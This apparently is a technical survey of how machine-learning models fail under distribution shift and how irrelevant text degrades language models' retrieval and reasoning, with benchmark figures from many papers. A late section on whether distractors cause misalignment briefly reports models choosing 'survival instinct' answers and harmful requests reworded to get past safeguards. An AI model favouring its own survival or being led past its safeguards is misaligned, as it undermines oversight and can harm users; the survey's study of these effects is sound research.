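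A third training home where both cues average $0.5y$ would expose the problem, because the sum averages $y$ there and needs a different weight. No other combination of the two cues passes in all three homes. In general, each environment adds an equation that a deceptive combination has to satisfy, and each cue adds a weight that can be adjusted to satisfy it.

This limit matters for tasks with many cues because it is a minimum number of environments, not examples. If 40 incidental features relate to the answer differently from home to home, the engineers need at least 41 training homes, and a million more demonstrations in the first 40 homes wouldn't help. Still, 41 is far fewer than the number of possible combinations of 40 features, so the method would be efficient if the linear model were realistic.

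Rosenfeld and colleagues show that invariant risk minimization offers much less when the features are mixed non-linearly in the input, as they are in photographs. They construct a classifier that ignores the environmental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It matches the ideal classifier on nearly all the training data and incurs almost no penalty. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the theorem's distance parameter, the two classifiers differ on at most about four training inputs in a million. In a sufficiently different environment, the constructed classifier behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and if the cues reverse strongly enough, nearly all its answers are wrong. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and training might not find it. But a low penalty on the training environments can't rule it out unless those environments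 roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case ordinary training should work about as well.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that IRMv1 behaves quite differently from the original IRM objective and fails even on simple problems. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) finds that even with enough environments and a penalty close to zero, IRMv1 can fail if each environment supplies too little data.

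### Removing a cue, or reducing its weight

Data augmentation is more direct. If engineers know that colour is incidental, they can train on copies of each picture with the colours changed, so that colour no longer predicts the answer. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this "feature removal". Robotics researchers randomise simulated scenes for the same reason, and some developers train language models on noisy prompts.

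Engineers have to know which features to remove, and a feature that is incidental in one task may matter in another. Randomising colours would ruin the training data for "put the brown mug in the sink", and mirroring images would ruin it for "put it to the left of the kettle". Training against one kind of change may not protect against others. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, a network trained on adversarial noise had an average error of 50.2%. Its error was lower than that of Wang and colleagues' adaptive method on noisy pictures but higher on every other kind of corruption.

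Engineers can also let a model learn the misleading cue and correct the model afterwards. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary training teaches a network features of both the object and the background, so the problem is how the last layer weighs them. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains the whole network in the usual way, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a much smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. Only this smaller dataset needs group labels.

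In the example with 16 cues, ordinary training gives the shape measurement a weight of 2.25 and each cue a weight of 0.5. On data where the cues are uninformative, the best weights are 2.25 for shape and zero for each cue. Refitting the weights on such data restores accuracy to 93.3%, however the cues change in deployment. But if an earlier layer had already added all 17 measurements into a single score, the last layer would receive only that score, and no new weight could separate shape from the cues.

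In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) find that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to selected features from all the layers instead significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Retraining the last layer also recovered only part of the accuracy lost on ObjectNet. Its photographs differ from ImageNet's in several ways at once, whereas Waterbirds has one known misleading cue.

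### Adapting during use

A model can also adjust itself to the inputs it meets after deployment. Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, needs neither the original training data nor any new labels. It makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives class $c$. A prediction split evenly between "mug" and "bowl" has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 90 to 10 has 0.33. Confident predictions are more often correct, and the method relies on this.

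Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by a scale and add a shift. For every batch of test images, Tent

1. recalculates the means and standard deviations from that batch;
2. makes its predictions;
3. moves the scales and shifts in the direction that lowers the entropy, which affects the next batch.

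The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the means and standard deviations alone. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recalculation alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from recalculation. Tent can also make a model worse. It raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on house numbers.

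These successes came from large, shuffled batches with one kind of corruption at a time. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed these favourable conditions and tested three networks on severely corrupted pictures. The table shows two of them. Before adaptation, a ResNet-50 that normalises each batch had 18.0% accuracy, and a vision transformer that normalises each image separately had 29.9%.

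| Order of the test images | ResNet-50 with Tent | Transformer with Tent | Transformer with SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.1% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| 15 corruptions mixed together | 2.3% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Sorted by class | 2.1% | 47.3% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 classes, 0.1% is chance level. A mean from one picture is unreliable, and a mean over a mix of snowy and blurred pictures suits neither kind. In a batch that contains only mugs, subtracting the mean also removes some of the features the mugs share.

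Normalising each image separately avoids these errors, but adaptation can still collapse. A model that gives every image the same answer with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Niu and colleagues found that the collapse coincided with a sudden jump in gradient size. Their method, SAR, skips images whose predictions are too uncertain, favours parameter settings where small changes have little effect, and restores the original parameters when the entropy falls too low. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports gains of 2% to 5% over the strongest competing method on batches that mix several kinds of corruption.

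A robot in a kitchen faces the conditions that made Tent fail. Its images arrive one at a time, the lighting changes, and it may see only mugs for ten minutes and then only pans. SAR handles this kind of stream better, but raising a model's confidence can't correct a shortcut it has learned. If the model labels every object on a grey table a mug with high confidence, its entropy is already low, so adaptation changes almost nothing.

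### When every method gets the same tuning

Researchers who propose a method usually compare it with ordinary training, but they may not tune both with equal care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test framework called DomainBed to make the comparison fair. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita has pictures from wildlife cameras in four places. For each method, they trained networks on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

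The table shows five of the nine methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across domains. Colored MNIST consists of digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. The last column comes from a run whose settings were chosen using data from the test domain.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
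|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

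In the Colored MNIST columns, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points when the researchers chose its settings on the test domain. The advantage disappeared when they chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, where using colour helps. This is a practical problem for invariance methods, because a team about to deploy a model in an unknown setting has no test domain to tune on.

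Group DRO's result on DomainBed is consistent with its success on Waterbirds. The four Waterbirds groups were defined by combinations of bird type and background, and all of them appeared in training. In DomainBed, each group is a whole domain, and the test domain is left out of training.

Later papers report that some methods beat ordinary training, a possibility Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't rule out. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains on all the real datasets, but it chose its settings on the test domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reran the tests on PACS, where a newer method, Fishr, reached 85.5%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation.

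Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because rerunning the same method can change its score by more. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores on Terra Incognita of 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for CORAL. Its own reruns gave 49.0% and 41.6%, which moved ordinary training from 1.5 points behind CORAL to 7.4 points ahead.

### What stronger pretrained models change

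The starting model now often makes a larger difference than the training method. DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet, while comparisons from 2026 use models such as CLIP. On DomainNet, a set of six domains that includes sketches and paintings, ordinary training scored 41.2% in DomainBed. *From Global to Local* (2026) lists 59.8% for ERM++, a carefully tuned form of ordinary training, with a larger and more recent type of network. The paper's own method reached 61.0%, 1.2 points more, and a standard way of tuning CLIP's text prompts reached 57.2%.

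Special training methods also help less when the starting model is strong. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds that the gains from competing methods often almost disappear or become losses, although it reports that its own method still helps. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the proposed method performed best on three datasets. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole pretrained network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, their method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. The network had already learned from similar photographs in ImageNet, which left little room for improvement.

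CLIP can even work without training on the task. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) finds that methods built on vision-language models consistently beat the classical ones, and that its own method does so without any images from the training domains. Part of this advantage may come from the models having seen similar images in training, since the web contains many sketches and cartoons.

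*SHED* (2026) reports that CLIP without further training scored 82.4% on Office-Home, which contains artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Ordinary training in DomainBed had scored 67.5%. On the wildlife camera pictures in Terra Incognita, a harder test, CLIP scored only 33.4%, well below the 47.2% that ordinary training had reached in DomainBed. The DomainBed model had a smaller pretraining set but was trained on labelled pictures from the other cameras. Tuning CLIP's prompts on such pictures raised its accuracy to as much as 50.4%. But one of the same prompt-tuning methods made CLIP less accurate than it had been without tuning on PACS and on VLCS, another set of photographs.

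## How irrelevant text competes for a language model's attention

Unlike the image classifiers, which failed when their pictures changed, a language model can fail even when the question and the passage that answers it stay the same, if many other passages are added. Suppose a household assistant receives the owner's note about where the mugs go, along with her recipes, old shopping lists and notes about where the plates and glasses go. The notes about plates and glasses are hard distractors because they are harder to tell apart from the answer than the recipes are.

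### How attention divides its weight

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, in which information passes between tokens through a mechanism called attention. A transformer has many attention heads working in parallel. Before the model produces its next token, each head computes a list of numbers $q$ (the query) from the latest token and compares it with a list $k_j$ (the key) from each token so far. With lists of length $d$, the score of token $j$ is $z_j=q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

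$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{z_\ell}}$$

The head then uses these weights to average the information from all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, so any token added to the text takes some weight from the others.

How much attention irrelevant text takes depends on its tokens' scores. Each token's weight is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so if one needed token scores 5 and 100 irrelevant tokens score 0, the needed token gets 60% of the weight, because $e^5$ is about 148. Adding another 900 tokens that score 0 would reduce this to 13%. Adding just ten tokens that score 4 instead would reduce it from 60% to 19%, since each counts as much as 55 tokens that score 0.

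### Why the first hard distractors do most of the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derive what happens when hard distractors replace easier ones in a context of fixed length. Let the needed passage have $T_g$ tokens with score $z$, and let the distractors have $T_d$ tokens in total. A share $p$ of these are hard and score $z-\Delta_h$, while the rest score $z-\Delta_e$, which is lower. The question and instructions add $T_o$ tokens with score $z-\Delta_o$. Every term in the softmax then contains $e^z$, which cancels, and the weight on the needed passage is

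$$\alpha(p)=\frac{T_g}{T_g+(1-p)T_d\,e^{-\Delta_e}+p\,T_d\,e^{-\Delta_h}+T_o\,e^{-\Delta_o}}$$

Dividing through by $T_g$ gives

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)a+pb+c}$$

$$a=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e},\qquad b=\frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h},\qquad c=\frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}$$

Here $a$ is the distractors' total pull relative to the needed passage if they are all easy, $b$ is the same quantity if they are all hard, and $c$ is the relative pull of the question and instructions. The printed lemma omits the division by $T_g$, which makes all three constants too large by the same factor but doesn't change the ratio $b/a$. That ratio determines the curve's shape in a long context.

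The slope of the curve is $-(b-a)$ divided by the square of the denominator. The denominator grows with $p$, so the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens. When the context is long enough for 1 and $c$ to be negligible,

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)}\approx\frac{1}{1+p\,(b/a-1)}$$

If a hard distractor scores 4 higher than an easy one, $b/a=e^4\approx54.6$, which gives these values:

| Share of distractors that are hard | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
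|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight left on the needed passage | 100% | 65% | 27% | 16% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The first 10% of hard distractors removes 84% of the attention weight. By then the hard distractors have most of the total, so adding more mainly takes weight from other hard distractors.

Gao and colleagues measured these gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 1% to 2% of attention heads that pick out relevant text. The average gap between hard and easy distractors was 5.83, so a hard token had about 340 times the attention weight of an easy one. The gap was 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard and 4.1 when 90% were, so the real curve falls even earlier than it would if the gap were constant.

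With the division by $T_g$ restored, the formula also implies that hard distractors reduce the weight on the needed passage less in short contexts. Suppose the passage has 125 tokens, $\Delta_e=8$ and $\Delta_h=2.5$ (close to the measured values), and $c$ is ignored. Making 10% of the distractors hard then cuts the weight on the passage from 74% to 10% in a context of 128,000 tokens, but only from 99% to 79% in a context of 4,000 tokens.

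Gao and colleagues tested whether accuracy follows the same pattern, using questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. They placed the passage with the answer at a random point among distractors and varied the total length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 examples per setting. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question, and a second model checked that none contained the answer. The easy distractors repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens.

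| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | All hard | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard distractor reduced accuracy equally, the last column would show 10%. The shares are rough because each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3.5 points. The paper's text gives 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results give that figure for Llama-3.1-8B. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost no accuracy when 10% of the distractors were hard and 6.5 points when all of them were, so length did make the problem worse.

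Irrelevant text can lower a model's score even when it doesn't resemble the answer. When random Wikipedia passages replaced the repeated sentences, with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 68.0% to 44.5%. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed at 91.5% on Natural Questions but fell from 90.0% to 69.0% on HotpotQA, where a question may need facts from more than one passage. Replacing all the random passages with hard distractors did not change that HotpotQA score.

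The attention formula also doesn't explain the result of one direct test. Dividing every score by 0.9 before the softmax widens the gaps between scores, which should move weight towards the needed passage. Gao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the rest of the model had learned to work with the original weights. More weight on the right passage is not enough by itself to produce a better answer.

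### The highest-scoring distractor

The derivation gives all hard distractors the same score. In practice scores vary, and one distractor with an unusually high score can take most of the attention weight. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. In their model, the needed item scores at most $\gamma$, and $N$ competing distractors have independent Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the needed item's weight falls below a threshold $\rho$, accuracy is at most $a_0$, the accuracy of guessing.

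A single distractor that scores above $t=\gamma+\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ is enough to push the weight below $\rho$. The probability that all $N$ stay under $t$ is $\Phi(t/\sigma)^N$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard Gaussian probability, so accuracy satisfies

$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(t/\sigma)^N$$

Suppose the model needs half of the weight on the right item ($\rho=0.5$), guessing never succeeds, and $\gamma=3\sigma$. The limit on accuracy is then 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000. To keep that limit at 87%, $\gamma$ must rise to about $3.6\sigma$ for 1,000 distractors and $4.2\sigma$ for 10,000. For large $N$, the required $\gamma$ grows slowly, like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but a model with a fixed $\gamma$ eventually fails as $N$ increases.

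$N$ counts only distractors that seriously compete with the needed item, so it can be much smaller than the number of passages. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this distinction on Gemma-3-4B by hiding a sentence with a secret code among 50 others and asking for the code. They replaced between 0 and 50 of the other sentences with decoys, keeping the total fixed, and ran 15 trials for each number of decoys. The last row shows the accuracy expected from choosing a code at random.

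| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The curve has the expected shape, but the decoys used the same wording as the true sentence and differed only in the number. Nothing in the text identified the right code, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, and Gemma did about as well as chance. This result therefore gives little evidence about attention. In the more informative control conditions, accuracy stayed at 100% with as many as 400 unrelated sentences, and also when all the distractors contained codes with a different label, such as "backup code". On this simple task, neither the number of sentences nor a shared format caused errors as long as something distinguished the right answer.

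In another of their experiments, the model had to find one fact, such as the name of a fictional character's castle, among 300 records. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated. When every record named a different character's castle in the same wording, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Claude made only four errors in 36 answers, and about a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons. Claude also made no errors when the other characters had the same surname as the correct one, although those records used the same wording and should have been at least as confusing.

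Ghaffari and colleagues tested their assumptions that distractors' scores are Gaussian and independent. The scores were not Gaussian in either of the two models they examined, and they were not independent at 100 distractors. Even so, the average highest score in Llama-3-8B was within about 7% of the predicted $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations.

### Longer inputs in practice

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks designed to stay equally difficult as the input grew. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant text, so it benefits if long inputs cause problems, as The Decoder pointed out in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. But Chroma has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

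In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma added up to four distractors, such as advice from a professor or the worst advice from the same classmate. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. Performance also fell faster with length when the answer's wording was less similar to the question's. The attention formula would explain this if a less similar answer gets a lower score, and so a smaller margin over the rest of the text.

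A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations. Each model received either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Claude models had the largest gaps, mainly because they often declined to answer when they were uncertain. GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers in the distractor test. Declining to answer and answering wrongly both lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often a model misleads its user.

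In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Both versions contained the same sentences, so the amount of text and its subject matter can't explain the difference. Chroma doesn't claim to know the mechanism behind any of these results.

Accuracy can also start to drop well past the lengths that many tests use. Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 the same 100 HotpotQA questions while increasing the number of documents from about 29 (4,000 tokens) to about 3,700 (512,000 tokens). The model gave exactly the expected answer 66% of the time at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000, 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. This nine-point drop is modest for such a large increase in length, and its size is uncertain because the test used only 100 questions.

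### Where the answer appears

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question, and varied that passage's position. Models usually did best when it came at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model did worse than with no passages.

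This pattern is not universal. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally used the most recent text best. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. But *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list, so a position near the end isn't always an advantage. Chroma tried 11 positions in its retrieval test and found that position had no notable effect. Training can also reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in a long text significantly reduced the drop in performance on information in the middle.

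Ghaffari and colleagues repeated part of Liu's experiment with Gemma-3-4B and 40 questions. With 20 passages, accuracy was 52.5% when the passage containing the answer came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it came elsewhere. With that passage first, accuracy was 55% with either 10 or 30 passages. In this small sample, moving the passage affected accuracy more than tripling the number of passages.

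### When length hurts without distractors

A longer input can lower a model's accuracy even if the model finds all the relevant information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the original problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B did this correctly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

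Du and colleagues then replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, and performance still fell. They found a similar drop when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that they received no attention weight. Competition in the softmax cannot explain that result, because the model attended to the same tokens as in the short version and only the distance between the information and the question had changed.

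Performance also dropped when the relevant information came immediately before the question and the irrelevant text came earlier, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. Crowding and distance may each lower performance separately. The distance effect could arise because a token's position affects how the model processes it and models usually see fewer very long inputs in training, but these experiments don't establish that.

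The strongest evidence for these effects comes from small models. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Gemini model on four tasks each, with blank spaces added to the input. With 30,000 spaces, ten of the 12 scores fell by seven points or less and one rose. The remaining score, for Claude 3.5 on general knowledge, fell by 67.6 points, so a model can handle long inputs well on most tasks and still fail badly on one.

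The amount of text that models accept has grown much faster than the evidence about how well they use it. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists limits of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all released in April 2026. A higher limit doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses the text better. Liu and colleagues found that the standard and extended versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo performed almost identically on inputs short enough for both. None of the accuracy figures above come from the 2026 models, so it remains uncertain how much irrelevant text lowers those models' accuracy.

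## How clutter disrupts reasoning in language models

Even when a model finds the relevant text, irrelevant material can interfere with how it works out an answer. Early tests used arithmetic, where answers are easy to check. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), by Shi and colleagues, introduced GSM-IC, which is based on the elementary word problems in GSM8K. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) explains that GSM-IC takes 100 of these problems and adds one distracting sentence before the final question. LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered one problem correctly without the added sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary", but incorrectly with it. Shi and colleagues tried several prompting methods, and irrelevant information affected the results with all of them. GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, also adds statements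 that seem relevant to a word problem but don't change its answer.

The reasoning models of 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have much less trouble with GSM-IC. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that they kept high accuracy on it even when they reasoned at length. But GSM-IC adds only one sentence to an easy problem, and some models may have seen the problems in training.

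### More clutter and harder tasks

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added far more text to harder tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing datasets covering questions about documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Its 2,766 questions appear in four settings: with nothing added, or with random documents, unrelated chat history or hard distractors. The document datasets already had misleading passages. For the reasoning and alignment questions, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write long texts on the same theme, then removed any that gave away or changed the answer. In most of the datasets, the added text averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

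The table shows average scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the last row, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and it depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the 11 scores:

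$$H=\frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11}1/s_i}$$

A score close to zero can determine a harmonic mean almost alone, because its reciprocal is very large. With hard distractors, the small model scored 0.8 on a set of retail tasks, and this one score accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. The model's ordinary average falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean falls by 38% and the ordinary average by 29%.

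The damage also varied greatly between tasks. Hard distractors cut Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that need facts from several documents, and from 70.2 to 35.2 on a set of logic problems. On competition mathematics, the score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. The distractors for the mathematics problems were shorter than the others, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

Two further experiments suggest that length was not the main cause. Lee and colleagues mixed different types of distractor while keeping the total length constant, and the mixtures lowered scores more than any single type. They also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the less accurate the models were and the more reasoning they wrote. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were generally more robust, but the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions performed almost identically.

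Lee and colleagues gave their models a retriever, a calculator and a procedure for working in several steps. This raised scores when nothing was added to the question, but in all three noisy settings the models did worse with tools than without. Lee and colleagues suggest that the procedure makes a model more likely to rely on whatever its tools return. A conclusion based on a distractor then becomes an input to the next step, where it may lead to another unhelpful search. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately.

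### Whether distractors cause misalignment

Lee and colleagues also claim that random, harmless text can cause "misalignment", in which a model stops behaving as its developers intended. Their main example is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They write that random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, but in their detailed results those low scores are for hard distractors. Gemini scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chat history, and DeepSeek scored 87.0 and 85.0.

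Better evidence for the claim comes from a multiple-choice test of "survival instinct", where random chat history lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7. But a model can choose a worrying answer because it has lost track of the question. The same kind of chat history cut Gemini's score from 74.8 to 40.0 on the retail tasks, which do not test for dangerous inclinations, so general confusion could explain both drops.

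Another experiment used harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. Adding random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%, an improvement in safety, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase noticeably. The distractors changed how the models behaved on safety tests, but these results don't show a consistent shift towards harmful aims.

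### The same problem, presented differently

NoisyBench adds text to a question. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, also rearrange the text that the model needs. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps each problem and its answer fixed and changes one feature of the presentation at a time. It has three kinds of problem:

- arithmetic word problems;
- chains in which A becomes B, B becomes C and so on, where the model has to connect the two ends;
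- analogies, where the model infers a rule for changing symbols from a few examples.

A prompt usually contains several such problems, and the model has to answer only one. The table gives accuracy before and after each change, averaged over five open models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters.

| Change | Arithmetic | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 problems in the prompt instead of 1 | 89.3% → 86.8% | 93.3% → 90.8% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
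| Other problems resemble the target more closely | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| The model must also count the word "the" | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
| Lines from different problems are interleaved | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| The model must infer one element | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Nineteen extra problems made little difference to arithmetic and chains, although with 50 problems in the prompt, accuracy fell to 75.3% on arithmetic and 78.6% on chains. Accuracy on analogies fell with far fewer extra problems, because each extra example suggests another rule that the model might apply. In a chain problem, the names in the question identify the right chain, so a similar chain nearby did not reduce accuracy. Ghaffari and colleagues similarly found that hundreds of extra sentences caused no errors in tasks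 with secret codes, as long as something distinguished the right answer.

Interleaving the lines of different problems lowered arithmetic accuracy more than any other change. Each line was labeled with the problem it belonged to, so a model could still have reassembled the target problem. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the lines within each problem but kept the problems separate, accuracy was 76.3%. The contrast between adding problems and interleaving them was clearest in Qwen3-14B. It solved 92.5% of the arithmetic problems when each appeared alone and 91.0% when each appeared among 50, but interleaving lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 65.0%.

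For chains, accuracy fell most, by nearly 37 points, when a name was replaced with a phrase referring back to it. In an example from the paper, "Rodipu is converted into Tisape" becomes "The latter is converted into Tisape", directly after a sentence that ends with "Rodipu", so the missing name is still in the prompt. In the arithmetic problems, the replacement phrase was "the first person mentioned". Some of the errors on those problems may reflect a real ambiguity, because the prompt also contained other problems with other people in them.

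These models were fairly small, and the prompts asked for only a brief explanation with each answer. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and, again, Qwen3-14B on real documents. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. On legal contracts, the average score fell from 74.4 with one excerpt to 47.5 with 50. On scientific papers, it fell from 45.7 with one paper to 23.7 with seven. Irrelevant documents therefore remain a problem for stronger models. Gupta and colleagues didn't test interleaving or inference on this material, because both are difficult to change in a real document without making the question itself harder.

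### When all the facts matter

Some tasks are hard because the model has to combine many relevant cues. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) separates this difficulty from the amount of input. It defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent items a solver must consider together in one step of reasoning.

In one type of puzzle, the solver must find the missing number in a square grid. If each number equals the previous one plus a fixed amount, the solver needs only the previous number and that amount, so the complexity is 2 for a grid of any size. If the last number in a row depends on the sum of all the others, the complexity grows with the length of the row.

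The study gave such grids to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, with eight possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 12.5% on average. With simple rules, the models were at least 91% accurate even on grids of 900 numbers. With the row-sum rule, Claude and Gemini did no better than chance on grids of 81 numbers, and GPT-5.2 reached only 21%. In another task, each number depended on four earlier ones. Accuracy on this task rose from 56–64% to 77–87% with larger inputs, probably because they contained more examples of the rule.

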